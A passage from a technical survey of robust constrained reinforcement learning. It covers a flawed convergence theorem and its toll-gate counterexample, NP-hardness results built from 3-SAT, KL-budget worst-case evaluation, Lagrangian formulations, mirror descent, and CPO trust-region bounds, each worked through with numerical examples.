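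Deep learning papers had already used the form. So and Fan (2023) used it to train controllers that must bring a system to rest while avoiding dangerous states, a task called stabilise-avoid control. So, Ge and Fan (2024) used it for reaching a goal at minimum cost while avoiding hazards. Kitamura and colleagues report that both had good experimental results but that neither proved that training reaches the best policy.

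They also considered bringing the multiplier back by attaching one to the epigraph constraint. This would allow a single loop instead of solving a full problem for every target. But they could not prove strong duality for that version, because the smallest achievable violation may not be a convex function of the target.

### Random test problems

The experiments compared EpiRC-PGS with a Lagrangian method that raises and lowers the multipliers by gradient steps. Both methods took the same number of policy steps in each inner loop. Every test problem had five constraints, with thresholds that left at least one feasible policy. Results are averages over ten random seeds.

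| Setting | States and actions | Discount factor | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random environments | 7 and 4 | 0.995 | Its averaged policy was infeasible |
| Rectangular set around one environment | 5 and 3 | 0.99 | Its current policy was infeasible |
| One known environment | 7 and 4 | 0.99 | Near-optimal only after averaging occupancy measures |

EpiRC-PGS quickly found a feasible, low-cost policy in all three settings. With one known environment, averaging the Lagrangian method's occupancy measures came close to the optimum, but averaging its action probabilities did not.

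Kitamura and colleagues computed the optimum for comparison, using linear programming, only in that setting. In the two settings with uncertainty, EpiRC-PGS beat this baseline on very small problems, but the experiments don't show whether it came close to the best policy.

Ganguly and colleagues later tested EpiRC-PGS on a river-swim problem, in which a swimmer moves between six islands, with rewards only at the two ends and more danger further downstream. EpiRC-PGS found no feasible policy, while their own method did. They also point out that when worst-case estimates are noisy, one wrong decision makes bisection discard the half of the range that contains the answer. Kitamura and colleagues prove that if every estimation error is within some limit, these errors add at most twice that limit to the final error. But this condition is hard to ensure when the worst case comes from a neural network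 or a small sample.

### The false step

The guarantee depended on the claim that gradient descent on the inner problem can stop only at an optimal policy. The difficulty arises when several costs or environments tie for worst. Each has its own gradient, and descent can stop if some weighted average of these gradients gives no direction of improvement.

The proof correctly shows that a policy is optimal if any one of the tied gradients offers no improvement. It then states that if an average of these gradients offers no improvement, then one of the gradients doesn't either. This is false because 1 and −1 average to zero, but neither is zero.

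The epigraph form was supposed to remove this conflict. It stops the gradients from cancelling in a sum, but they can still cancel over successive steps. When two costs or environments are nearly tied for worst, a step on the gradient of one makes the other the worst, and the next step undoes the first.

Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023) had already published a similar theorem for problems without constraints, but its proof bounded a positive quantity by a negative one. Kitamura and colleagues noticed that mistake in 2024 and believed their own proof corrected it. Both papers assumed that the algorithm could compute worst cases and gradients, which seemed to avoid the known difficulty of checking a worst case.

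### Two rooms and a toll gate

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that the theorem itself is false, using a counterexample with three states, two actions and two environments.

In this example, a robot moves between rooms A and B, with a toll gate between them that costs 1 to leave. In environment 1, action 1 takes the robot to A from either room for free. Action 2 takes it from A through the gate to B, or keeps it in B if it is already there. Environment 2 is the same with the rooms swapped. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot starts in each room with probability 0.45 and at the gate with probability 0.1.

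A robot that always chooses action 1 pays the toll only if it starts at the gate, so its expected cost is 0.1. A robot that always chooses action 2 also pays once if it starts in the wrong room. That toll comes one step later, so its discounted cost is 0.9, and the robot's total expected cost is 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505. The rooms are symmetric, so this total is the same in both environments.

Getting from the bad policy to the good one means passing through worse policies. The table shows robots that choose action 1 with the same probability in both rooms.

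| Probability of action 1 | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

A robot that mixes the actions keeps incurring the toll. In environment 1, it stays in room B as long as it chooses action 2, but choosing action 1 even once moves it to room A, and the next action 2 sends it back through the gate.

Changing the policy in only one room doesn't help either. Let x and y be small probabilities of choosing action 1 in rooms A and B. Starting from the policy that always chooses action 2, the expected cost changes by about

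−0.04x + 7.33y in environment 1, and 7.33x − 0.04y in environment 2.

Raising x slightly lowers the discounted cost in environment 1, because it sometimes delays the toll by a step, but raises the cost far more in environment 2, where room A is the place to rest. Raising y has the same effects with the environments swapped. Raising x, y or both therefore increases the larger of the two costs, so the policy is a strict local minimum.

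Kitamura and colleagues also follow the algorithm from this policy. If the first step raises x slightly, environment 2 becomes the worst. The next step brings x back to zero and may raise y slightly, which makes environment 1 the worst, and so on. They prove that, for a small enough step size η, no action probability ever moves more than 3η from its starting value.

With no constraints, the epigraph's inner problem is to minimise a worst-case cost, so this example directly contradicts the 2024 theorem.

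| Result from 2024 | Status |
|---|---|
| Theorem 1: descent on the Lagrangian can stop at a bad policy | Stands, with the smaller δ |
| Theorem 2: the epigraph form has the same best policies as the original problem | Stands |
| Theorem 3: bisection works if a subroutine solves each inner problem | Stands, but needs such a subroutine |
| Theorem 4: the inner problem has no bad stopping points | False |
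| Theorem 5: gradient descent solves the inner problem | False |
| Corollary 1: the whole algorithm finds a near-optimal policy | False |

The erratum lists only Theorem 4 and Corollary 1, but Theorem 5 also fails. Its proof uses Theorem 4, and the theorem allows any starting policy, including the one that always chooses action 2.

In this example, restarting from a different policy could find the answer, but the follow-up's hardness results show that no such fix can be both fast and reliable in general.

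### Three tasks that can be hard

Solving a robust constrained problem involves three tasks, and each can be NP-hard under different conditions.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that evaluating a policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, as in the graph-tour example. It is easy for rectangular sets and for a finite list of environments, where the algorithm can compute the cost in each environment and take the highest.

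Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even for a finite list of environments, where evaluating a policy is easy. Earlier proofs covered only exact solutions or policies that never randomise. The new proof also covers rough approximations. At γ = 0.9, where costs run from 0 to 10, it is NP-hard to find a policy whose cost is within 3.6 of the best.

Kitamura and colleagues prove that, with several constraints, deciding whether any policy satisfies them all is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. This decision does not involve the objective, so dropping the objective would not make the problem easier.

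Both new proofs start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. The task is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause has three conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and holds if at least one of them does.

For the finite list, the proof turns each clause into an environment.

1. The agent starts in the same state every time, and environment m moves it to a state that stands for clause m.
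2. There the agent picks one of the clause's three variables and moves to a state that stands for that variable.
3. In the variable's state, it chooses "true" or "false". If the choice satisfies clause m, the agent goes to a state with no further cost. Otherwise it goes to a state that costs 1 at every step forever.

The agent cannot tell from a variable's state which clause led it there, so the policy must treat each variable the same way in every environment. This amounts to choosing one truth value for each variable. If some assignment satisfies all the clauses, a policy that follows it has zero cost in every environment.

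Suppose instead that no assignment satisfies every clause. The agent may randomise, but rounding each of its choices to the more likely value gives an ordinary assignment, which must break some clause. In that clause's environment, all three options fail at least half the time. Costs begin after three steps, so the worst-case cost is at least 0.5γ³/(1 − γ), or 3.645 at γ = 0.9. An algorithm that always came within less than this amount of the best policy's cost would solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

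The proof for rectangular sets moves the clauses from the environments into the constraints. The adversary now decides only which clause comes after the start, and there is one constraint per clause. Once the agent reaches a variable's state, it stays there. With γ = 0.9, constraint m adds about 0.91 to its total for each step at which the agent's choice fits clause m, and 1 for each step at which it does not. It adds another 0.91 in the state for clause m, so the worst case for that constraint is that the adversary sends the agent there. If every constraint has a limit of about 8.18, a feasible policy exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If the puzzle has none, every policy exceeds some limit by at least 0.37.

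Checking a given policy in this problem is easy because the adversary has only one decision to make, but finding a policy that passes the check is hard. Even measuring every constraint perfectly and instantly would therefore not guarantee that the primal-dual loop finds such a policy quickly in every case.

These results concern the hardest problems of each type, so EpiRC-PGS can still do well on small random problems, as it did in its paper's experiments. The construction needs as many constraints as the puzzle has clauses, so it does not show that problems with one or two constraints are hard. Hardness results for another objective, worst-case regret, followed in August 2026. Regret is how much less a policy achieves in an environment than the best policy for that environment would.

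### When descent does succeed

Kitamura and colleagues give two conditions, either of which rules out bad stopping points as long as every state has some chance of being the starting state.

Descent solves the epigraph's inner problem if each policy has only one worst set of transition probabilities, even if different cost functions tie. This condition holds whenever only the costs are uncertain. Part of the 2024 paper therefore still holds, because an ordinary constrained problem has a single known environment and its inner problem only compares costs.

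Penalising the adversary for moving away from the nominal environment can also make the worst case unique. This works for a single objective, but not in general for a robust constrained problem, because two constraints can tie and each have a different worst environment.

**For every policy, one of the tied worst cases must give every action in every state at least as high an expected cost as the others do.** Any change that looks like an improvement in this case is then an improvement in all of them. Rectangular sets have this property when there is a single objective, and so do some sets in which a few shared factors determine all the transitions.

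The toll-gate example fails both conditions. The two environments tie at the bad policy, and the effect of an action depends on the environment. Choosing action 2 in room A leads to a cost of 0.9 in environment 1 and none in environment 2, while in room B it is the other way round.

Even where descent works, the guarantee is weak. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the best policy grows like 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε for ordinary problems. It also grows with the eighteenth power of 1/(1 − γ). Whether that rate can be improved is an open question.

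The case where the adversary chooses separately for each state but not for each action is also open. Other methods solve such problems efficiently, and Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that descent does too. They give an example of this type that meets neither condition but has no bad stopping points, which shows that the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

### A later guarantee and its assumptions

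Ganguly and colleagues proposed a faster algorithm in 2025, before the hardness results appeared. Instead of searching for a target, they divide the objective cost by a large constant and minimise

the largest of J₀(π)/λ, J₁(π) − b₁ + ξ, …, J_N(π) − b_N + ξ.

Here λ is a fixed number rather than a learned multiplier, and ξ is a safety margin. If any constraint falls short of its margin by enough, its term is the largest and the algorithm works on that constraint. Otherwise it works on the objective. λ is 50 in all the main experiments.

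The paper proves that the algorithm finds a feasible policy within ε of the best after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The proof covers rectangular sets, for which finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. The two results are compatible because the proof depends on assumptions that the hard problems violate.

One assumption limits the adversary by requiring every transition probability to stay below 1/γ times its nominal value. At γ = 0.99, a slip that normally happens 10% of the time could happen at most about 10.1% of the time. In the 3-SAT construction, the adversary can send the agent to any clause with certainty, so the assumption would require the nominal environment to give every clause a probability above γ. That is impossible with two clauses if γ is at least 0.5, and with enough clauses at any γ.

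The proof also assumes that a single policy is best from every starting state. This holds in many problems with one objective, but it can easily fail when there are constraints. A robot that starts in the charging dock has already met its charging requirement, so its best policy is never to dock again, but a robot that starts at work must sometimes dock. The 3-SAT construction has the same problem whenever one clause needs a variable to be true and another needs it to be false. The best policy starting from that variable's state hedges between true and false, while a policy that solves the whole puzzle generally must choose one.

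A third assumption is that the best policy satisfies every constraint by a known margin ξ. The best docking policy has no such margin, because it charges exactly as much as the floor requires. Ganguly and colleagues can drop this assumption, while keeping the other two, if they allow the policy to violate the constraints by up to ε. The number of steps then grows like 1/ε⁴.

The experiments did not enforce the limit on the adversary, and the algorithm still found feasible policies. Its results on river-swim are therefore evidence that the method can work when the theorem's conditions don't hold, but the theorem does not explain why.

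## Computing the worst case when the adversary acts separately in each state

Although finding a feasible policy can be NP-hard with a rectangular uncertainty set, evaluating a given policy takes little computation because an algorithm can compute the worst-case return one state at a time.

### The adversary's own decision problem

Let V(s) be the worst-case return from state s onwards, and let 𝒫(s, a) be the set of transition probabilities that the adversary may choose after action a in state s. The robust Bellman equation is

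V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same equation without the minimum. Computing the minimum is a small optimization problem in which the adversary shifts as much probability as it can towards the next states with the lowest values.

Grand-Clément explains that this works because, once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces a Markov decision process of its own. The states are the same, the adversary's actions are choices of transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Rectangularity lets the adversary choose independently in each state, as an agent in an ordinary Markov decision process can. The argument requires independence only between states, so it also holds when the adversary's choices for the agent's different actions in one state are linked.

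To solve the equation, an algorithm starts from any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing the error to 1% of its starting size takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

For the docking robot that tries to dock at every opportunity, the recursion starts with both values at zero. After one round, being at work is worth 1 and being in the dock is worth 0, so the adversary helps docking succeed by picking the lowest failure probability, 0.25. Over the next four rounds, the value of being at work rises to 1.125, 1.328, 1.377 and 1.421, approaching the exact value of 1.455. When the recursion evaluates charging instead, the dock is the more valuable state, so the adversary picks a failure probability of 0.75.

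### One number in place of a search over distributions

For a budget in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a multiplier makes the small minimisation even simpler. Let p̂ be the nominal distribution over next states. The adversary minimises Σ p(s′) V(s′) while keeping the divergence Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/p̂(s′)) at or below ρ. With a multiplier β > 0 on the budget, it minimises

Σ p(s′) V(s′) + β [ Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/p̂(s′)) − ρ ].

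Setting the derivative for each p(s′) to zero, and requiring the probabilities to sum to one, gives

p(s′) = p̂(s′) exp(−V(s′)/β) / E[exp(−V/β)],

where E is the average over the nominal distribution. The adversary makes every next state less likely in proportion to the exponential of its value. Putting this p back into the objective cancels the terms in V and leaves

−β log E[exp(−V/β)] − βρ.

Every β gives a lower bound on the worst-case value, and the highest of these bounds equals it.

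Suppose an action nominally leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1, and the budget is ρ = 0.1537.

| β | Bound on the worst-case value |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.418 |
| 0.5 | 0.676 |
| 0.741 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.688 |
| 2 | 0.567 |

The best β is about 0.741. At that β, exp(−1/β) is 0.259, so the adversary's weights are 0.9 × 0.259 and 0.1, which rescale to probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Their divergence from the nominal distribution is 0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) = 0.1537, which equals the budget. The worst-case value is 0.7, and the nominal value is 0.9.

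If the algorithm stops searching before it finds the best β, its estimate is too low, which errs on the safe side for a constraint, whereas stopping a search over environments early gives an estimate that is too high.

### What the samples have to supply

Apart from the values V, the formula needs only the nominal average of exp(−V/β) for each state and action from the environment. A simulator can provide this average by drawing several next states from the same state and action. A neural network usually provides the values, because a robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states for a table.

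Sampling can remove the safety margin. Because −log is convex, the sample estimate at a fixed β is too high on average, and picking the best β on the same samples raises it further. In the example, ten samples miss the bad state 35% of the time, and the estimate is then 1, higher than even the nominal value. The KL adversary can only reweight outcomes that appear in the sample, so a rare disaster missing from the sample does not lower the policy's estimated value.

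Taking the lowest sampled value instead would usually be too pessimistic. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, point out that putting all the weight on one of m samples gives a divergence of log m. For ten samples that is 2.3, or fifteen times the budget in the example.

The paper's method, RAPO, trains a network to predict 1/β for each state and action, since a full search at every training step would be slow. The paper shows that an error of δ in the prediction changes the value by at most a constant times δ², because the bound is flat near its maximum. In the example, using 0.8 instead of 0.741 lowers the bound only from 0.700 to 0.699.

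Minimizing the printed training loss, however, lowers the estimated value, whereas the formula requires the β that maximizes the bound. The loss includes a budget penalty only when the adversary exceeds the budget, so a very large β can give a low loss. At β = 10, the bound in the example is −0.64, which is below the value of every next state. The pseudocode reduces this error by using bisection to adjust each prediction to fit the budget, so the accuracy of the estimates probably depends on that correction.

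Another difficulty is that a deterministic simulator always returns the same next state for a given state and action, so a KL adversary has nothing to reweight. Kim and Sreenath therefore draw next states from several simulators with different physical parameters and give more weight to the simulators in which the policy does badly.

RAPO was tested on a simulated two-legged walker, with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque scaled one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO scored about as well as PPO, a standard method without an adversary, and outside that range it scored much better. In a second test, a drone carried a heavier payload on a longer cable than any in training. RAPO never crashed and had an average tracking error of 9.4 cm, while PPO crashed in 40% of flights and had an error of 18.2 cm in the rest.

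### Which worst case goes into the Lagrangian

RAPO has a single objective and no constraint. A constraint adds a second quantity to evaluate, and methods differ in which environment they use for each. Let J(π, P) be the return of policy π in environment P, and let C(π, P) be its constraint return there, which must be at least d.

The oldest method in this family dates from 2020. A follow-up, *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and colleagues, 2021), states the problem with separate worst cases for the return and the constraint. But its algorithm draws next states only from the environment that is worst for the return, and measures the constraint there too.

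This is a serious mistake in the docking problem, because the environment that is worst for work is best for charging. A robot that tries to dock with probability 0.14 charges 0.1 in that environment, so it appears to meet the floor, but its true worst-case charging is 0.034. Using the environment that is worst for charging would give the correct policy here, but would overstate its guaranteed work as 1.9 instead of 1.727.

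Wang and colleagues compute separate worst cases for the return and the constraint. They also object that the earlier method's gradient is wrong because it ignores how the worst environment changes with the policy. For the return, this objection is mistaken whenever the policy has only one worst environment. By the envelope theorem, the gradient of the worst-case return then equals the gradient with that environment held fixed. The objection is right about the constraint, because the earlier method uses an environment that is not the constraint's worst case.

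*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) instead looks for one environment that is worst for the whole Lagrangian, as does *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025).

| Method | Where it measures the return | Where it measures the constraint |
|---|---|---|
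| Russel and colleagues | Worst environment for the return | The same environment |
| Wang and colleagues | Worst environment for the return | Worst environment for the constraint |
| Bossens; Bossens and Nitanda | Worst environment for the Lagrangian | The same environment |

The separate and joint versions of the Lagrangian are

separate: min over P of J(π, P) + λ [ min over P of C(π, P) − d ],

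joint: min over P of [ J(π, P) + λ (C(π, P) − d) ].

The joint version is never lower, since two environments chosen separately can do at least as much damage as one.

For a fixed policy, the two versions agree when λ is chosen to minimise the Lagrangian, so both describe the same robust constrained problem. (Papers that minimise costs maximise over λ instead.) If the policy meets the constraint in every environment, the minimum is at λ = 0, where both versions equal the worst-case return. If it breaks the constraint in even one environment, raising λ lowers both versions without limit.

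The joint and separate versions differ when λ is fixed. In any one environment of the docking problem, work and charging add up to 2, so at λ = 1 the joint Lagrangian is 1.9 for every policy and the algorithm cannot use it to choose between them. The separate version is 1.727 for the best feasible policy. The lowest joint bound over all λ is also 1.9, so the joint version has a duality gap of 0.173, more than six times the separate version's gap of 0.027.

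The separate and joint versions also differ when λ has an upper limit, as it does in most algorithms. Suppose λ can be anything from 0 to 10, and the agent picks the policy whose lowest Lagrangian over that range is highest. It picks the correct policy with separate worst cases, but the joint version leads it to one that guarantees only 0.085 of charging instead of 0.1. This happens because the joint adversary has to choose between an environment that hurts work and one that hurts charging, and when the violation is small enough, hurting work lowers the Lagrangian more. Raising the limit on λ shrinks the violation but never removes it.

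The joint version is easier to optimise. For a fixed λ, it is the worst-case return of a single combined reward, plus a constant, so the robust Bellman equation applies directly. The separate version is a sum of two worst-case returns, and Zhang and colleagues proved that state-by-state updates cannot optimise such a sum in general.

### Mirror descent against a learned environment

Bossens also criticized the 2020 method for training against the full worst case from the start, which may be too hard for a policy that has learned nothing yet. He further objected that it sends extra probability to whichever state currently looks worst, so one bad estimate can abruptly change the transitions everywhere. He instead proposed an adversary that starts from the nominal environment and changes it in small gradient steps, with its own multiplier to keep the changes within budget. In tests on stock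 control and navigation, combining this adversary with the joint Lagrangian gave the best overall results.

Bossens and Nitanda keep both ideas and add a more careful policy update. Each round has three parts.

1. With the environment and multipliers fixed, the algorithm takes several mirror-descent steps on the policy. These make actions with better Lagrangian values exponentially more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the previous round's policy.
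2. With the policy fixed, it changes the environment by gradient steps that make the Lagrangian worse, and keeps the result inside the uncertainty set.
3. It measures each constraint in the new environment and updates the multipliers.

The analysed version weights each constraint by its multiplier plus a term for the current violation. Stooke and colleagues added a similar term to reduce oscillation.

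The paper proves a convergence rate for this version when the algorithm estimates values from samples. To bring the average error down to ε, it needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a tenfold smaller error takes about a thousand times as many samples. In terms of returns, the theorem guarantees two averages over the rounds:

- the return of each round's policy, in the environment that the adversary chose for that round, is on average at most about ε below what the best robust policy would earn in the same environments;
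- each constraint, measured in those same environments, is on average violated by at most about ε.

A third statement concerns the Lagrangian, but the proof bounds it only at the multipliers the algorithm uses. If λ were unbounded, a single infeasible policy would make the average error infinite.

The theorem does not bound the worst-case return or violation of any single policy, including the last one. The docking problem illustrates this, although its uncertainty set is far larger than the theorem allows. Suppose λ stays close to 1, and the algorithm uses the never-dock policy in 55% of rounds and the always-dock policy in 45%. When λ is slightly above 1, the adversary sets the failure probability to 0.75, at which the always-dock robot works 1.778 and charges 0.222. Averaged over all rounds, the robot works 1.9 and charges 0.1, which satisfies both guarantees. But the policies' worst-case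 work averages only 1.755, and more than half of them never charge.

The assumptions are also restrictive. The proof treats the adversary's updates as exact and limits how far any transition distribution may move from the nominal one. For two actions, one constraint and γ = 0.9, that limit is about 0.00009 times an unspecified constant, while the largest possible change is 2. Bossens and Nitanda also state that Slater's condition implies a zero duality gap, which is true in each environment separately but not for the robust problem, as the docking example shows.

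For exact gradients and fixed multipliers, they give faster rates, in which the error shrinks like 1/T over T rounds, or exponentially with an entropy bonus. The proof has a gap. It treats the algorithm's policy as the T-th step of some ordinary gradient-descent run, which is possible for any policy, and then applies the known error bound for such runs. This step doesn't depend on how the algorithm reached its policy, so it would apply equally to a bad one. The bound can still be true because it contains a constant that grows if the imagined run ever makes a good action very unlikely. Without a limit on that constant, the argument does not establish a rate.

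The experiments used two stock-control problems and a cart that must balance a pole without moving too fast. Bossens and Nitanda tested every policy in environments spread across the uncertainty set, and scored it by its return minus a large penalty for violating constraints. The table gives the lowest average score in any tested environment after the longer of two training periods. "Augmented" means the weight includes the term for the current violation.

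| Training | Cart and pole | Stock control, one product | Stock control, three products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary, ordinary multiplier | −17.8 | −939 | −5,469 |
| No adversary, augmented | −28.3 | −939 | −4,664 |
| Adversary, ordinary multiplier | 12.3 | −1,118 | −5,526 |
| Adversary, augmented | 13.1 | −940 | −3,118 |

Training against an adversary clearly helped on the cart and pole. With three products it helped only in the augmented version, and with one product it made no difference or did harm. Mirror descent learned faster than PPO. After 20,000 steps on the cart and pole, the mean score with an adversary and an ordinary multiplier was 34.3, against −39.4 for the equivalent version of PPO. After 200,000 steps the scores were 37.3 and 32.1. None of these tests compared the joint worst case with separate worst cases, so they do not show how much the looser Lagrangian hurts performance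 in practice.

### The cost of letting the adversary choose in every state

A rectangular adversary can be much more damaging than anything in the real world. A robot's mass or a floor's friction is the same in every state, but a rectangular adversary can choose whichever mass is worst for the robot in each state. In the warehouse, it can wet both aisles at once, so no policy guarantees a return of 5, even though some policy does in the real problem.

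Sets built from data add to the pessimism. Bossens sizes his sets so that, with a chosen probability, they contain the true transitions for every state and action at once. With 10 states, 2 actions and 95% confidence, his formula lets the adversary move 8% of the probability after 1,000 visits to a state and action, and 25% after 100 visits. With six visits or fewer, the adversary can choose any distribution. It can also make the maximum shift for every state and action at once, even though independent estimation errors would rarely all be in the worst direction.

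The main argument for rectangular sets is that evaluating a policy can be NP-hard with other sets. Grand-Clément argues that rectangularity is in some sense the weakest assumption under which the state-by-state method works. The pessimism is also safe, because a policy that meets its constraint against the rectangular adversary also meets it in every environment of the smaller, realistic set.

How much the adversary gains by choosing separately in each state also depends on the problem. If slippery floors are worst in every state, it gains nothing. Some disturbances do change from step to step. Kim and Sreenath note that the random forces on their drone come close to the rectangular model, whereas a payload mass that stays fixed for a whole flight corresponds to a weaker adversary. Their walker tests also fix the physics for each episode, so good results there do not show that a policy could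 withstand a rectangular adversary.

Designers can reduce the pessimism by shrinking the budget. Kim and Sreenath show that, for small KL budgets, the gap between nominal and worst-case values grows at most in proportion to the square root of the budget. In the example with nominal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, cutting ρ to a quarter reduces the loss from 0.2 to 0.092. But a smaller budget also makes the set less likely to contain the true environment. Other designs keep the size of each disturbance but limit how many states the adversary may disturb. Grand-Clément's notes discuss one such family, "lightning does not strike twice".

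## Checking the constraint only near the current policy

Evaluating one policy against a rectangular adversary takes little compute, but each training update means choosing among a vast number of candidate policies, and measuring each one would take new runs. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this by running only the current policy. Their algorithm, CPO, uses the data from those runs to predict how well similar policies would meet the constraint, and it limits each update to policies for which the prediction should be accurate. CPO has no adversary, but a later extension adds one.

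CPO places an upper bound on an expected discounted cost, whereas earlier examples placed a lower bound on a return. The mathematics is the same apart from the sign.

### Predicting a new policy's return from old data

Let V(s) be the old policy's expected return from state s. Run a new policy π′ and, at each step, record

r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Multiply the entry for time t by γᵗ and add them all up. Each γV(s′) cancels the V(s) subtracted at the next step, so the sum is the run's discounted reward minus V at the starting state. Averaged over many runs, this is J(π′) − J(π). For a given state and action, the average entry is A(s, a), the action's advantage over the old policy's usual behaviour. This proves the identity that Ding and colleagues use, known as the performance-difference identity:

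J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A(s, a) over the states and actions that π′ visits.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on.

The surrogate takes actions from the new policy but states from the old one. It can be estimated from old data alone by reweighting each recorded action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

The surrogate's error comes only from the difference in visits. Let ε be the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. The error is then at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total difference between the two policies' visiting frequencies. Achiam and colleagues prove that this total is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the policies' action probabilities, where distance means half the sum of the absolute differences. A single different action can send a run to different states for all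 its remaining steps, which is why the factor grows with the horizon. Together, these give

error ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)² × average distance between the policies.

Suppose the designer of the docking robot knows that docking attempts fail 75% of the time. The robot tries to dock with probability 0.8, which gives a charging value of 0.182, above the floor of 0.1. It therefore has room to dock less and work more. According to the surrogate, it can lower the probability to 0.404 and still meet the floor, but its charging value would actually be 0.096. The surrogate overestimates this value because a robot that docks less is at work more often, so it passes up more chances to dock than one would estimate from the old data.

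### From a limit at every state to an average

The trust region comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015). Its method, TRPO, has no constraint on cost. The theory measures the distance between two policies by their KL divergence at the state where they differ most. It guarantees improvement if the algorithm subtracts a penalty of 4γε/(1 − γ)² times that divergence, where ε is now the largest advantage of any single action. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the coefficient is 39,600, which makes the steps very small.

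TRPO replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, δ, on the divergence. Applying this limit at every state would create too many constraints, so TRPO limits the average divergence over the states that the old policy visits. Schulman and colleagues call this a heuristic and report that the two limits performed similarly in their experiments.

The bound in CPO already uses an average distance, which partly justifies the heuristic. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had earlier applied this kind of bound to TRPO. If the average KL divergence is at most δ, the average distance is at most √(δ/2).

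However, ε is still a maximum over all states, and an average limit permits large changes in states that the old policy rarely visits. If the old policy spends 1% of its discounted time in some state, an average limit of 0.01 allows a divergence of 1 there, provided nothing else changes. That is enough for the policy to go from choosing an action 37% of the time to choosing it every time. The surrogate gives this change little weight, which is too little if the new policy visits the state often.

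### One update of CPO

Even with surrogates, finding the best policy inside the trust region is impractical for a network with thousands of parameters. CPO therefore replaces the return and the cost with straight-line approximations. Let Δ be the change in the parameters, w the gradient of the return, b the gradient of the cost, and c the amount by which the current cost exceeds its limit. The update solves

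maximise w·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ Δ·HΔ ≤ δ.

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the KL divergence. The divergence needs a quadratic approximation because its value and slope are both zero at the current policy.

This small problem is convex, so Slater's condition is enough to close its duality gap. Its solution is

Δ = H⁻¹(w − λb)/τ,

where λ is the multiplier on the cost and τ the multiplier on the trust region. With a single constraint, both have explicit formulas.

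Suppose the policy has two parameters and H is the identity matrix, so δ = 0.01 makes the trust region a circle of radius 0.141. Let the return rise equally with both parameters, w = (1, 1), and let the cost depend only on the first, b = (1, 0). Without the constraint, the best step is (0.1, 0.1). If the current cost is 0.05 below its limit, that step would exceed the limit by 0.05. The constrained solution is (0.05, 0.132), with λ = 0.62 and τ = 7.56. If the current cost were more than 0.141 above its limit, no step inside the circle could bring it within the limit.

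A full round has four steps.

1. Run the current policy and estimate w, b, c and H.
2. If the small problem has a solution, compute the multipliers and the proposed step.
3. If it has none, take a recovery step instead, which ignores the return and lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows.
4. Shorten the step until it satisfies the surrogate constraint and the KL limit on the recorded data. This is called backtracking.

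CPO then discards λ and computes a new one in the next round, whereas the primal-dual loop carries its multiplier forward. Backtracking catches errors from the straight-line approximation but not errors in the surrogate, because CPO doesn't run the new policy until the next round.

Achiam and colleagues also build in a safety margin. In most of their tests, they add to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. This added cost discourages the agent from approaching unsafe states.

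### A possible violation of 1,400

If the new policy satisfies the surrogate constraint and stays inside the trust region, its true cost exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the bound is 0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. A typical limit in benchmark tests is 25, though the comparison is rough because those tests usually add up costs without discounting. The bound is uninformative in any case, because if each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100.

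ε could be much larger than 1, because an action that traps the agent in an unsafe state could have an advantage close to 100. Even with ε = 1, lowering the bound on the violation to 25 would require a δ of about 0.0000032, which makes each step 56 times shorter. The paper's experiments use γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 5,600 for ε = 1. The limits in those experiments range from 0.1 to 10.

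Achiam and colleagues describe a version that in theory would never break the constraint. It penalises distance from the old policy in both the objective and the cost estimate. They do not use it in practice because the penalties are so large when γ is close to 1 that the steps would be too small.

CPO can still work because the error in most problems is far smaller than the bound, which allows for an environment where every changed action does as much harm as possible for the rest of the run. The surrogate has the correct value and slope at the current policy, so the error usually shrinks with the square of the step size. CPO also measures the new policy's actual cost in the next round, so old errors don't accumulate.

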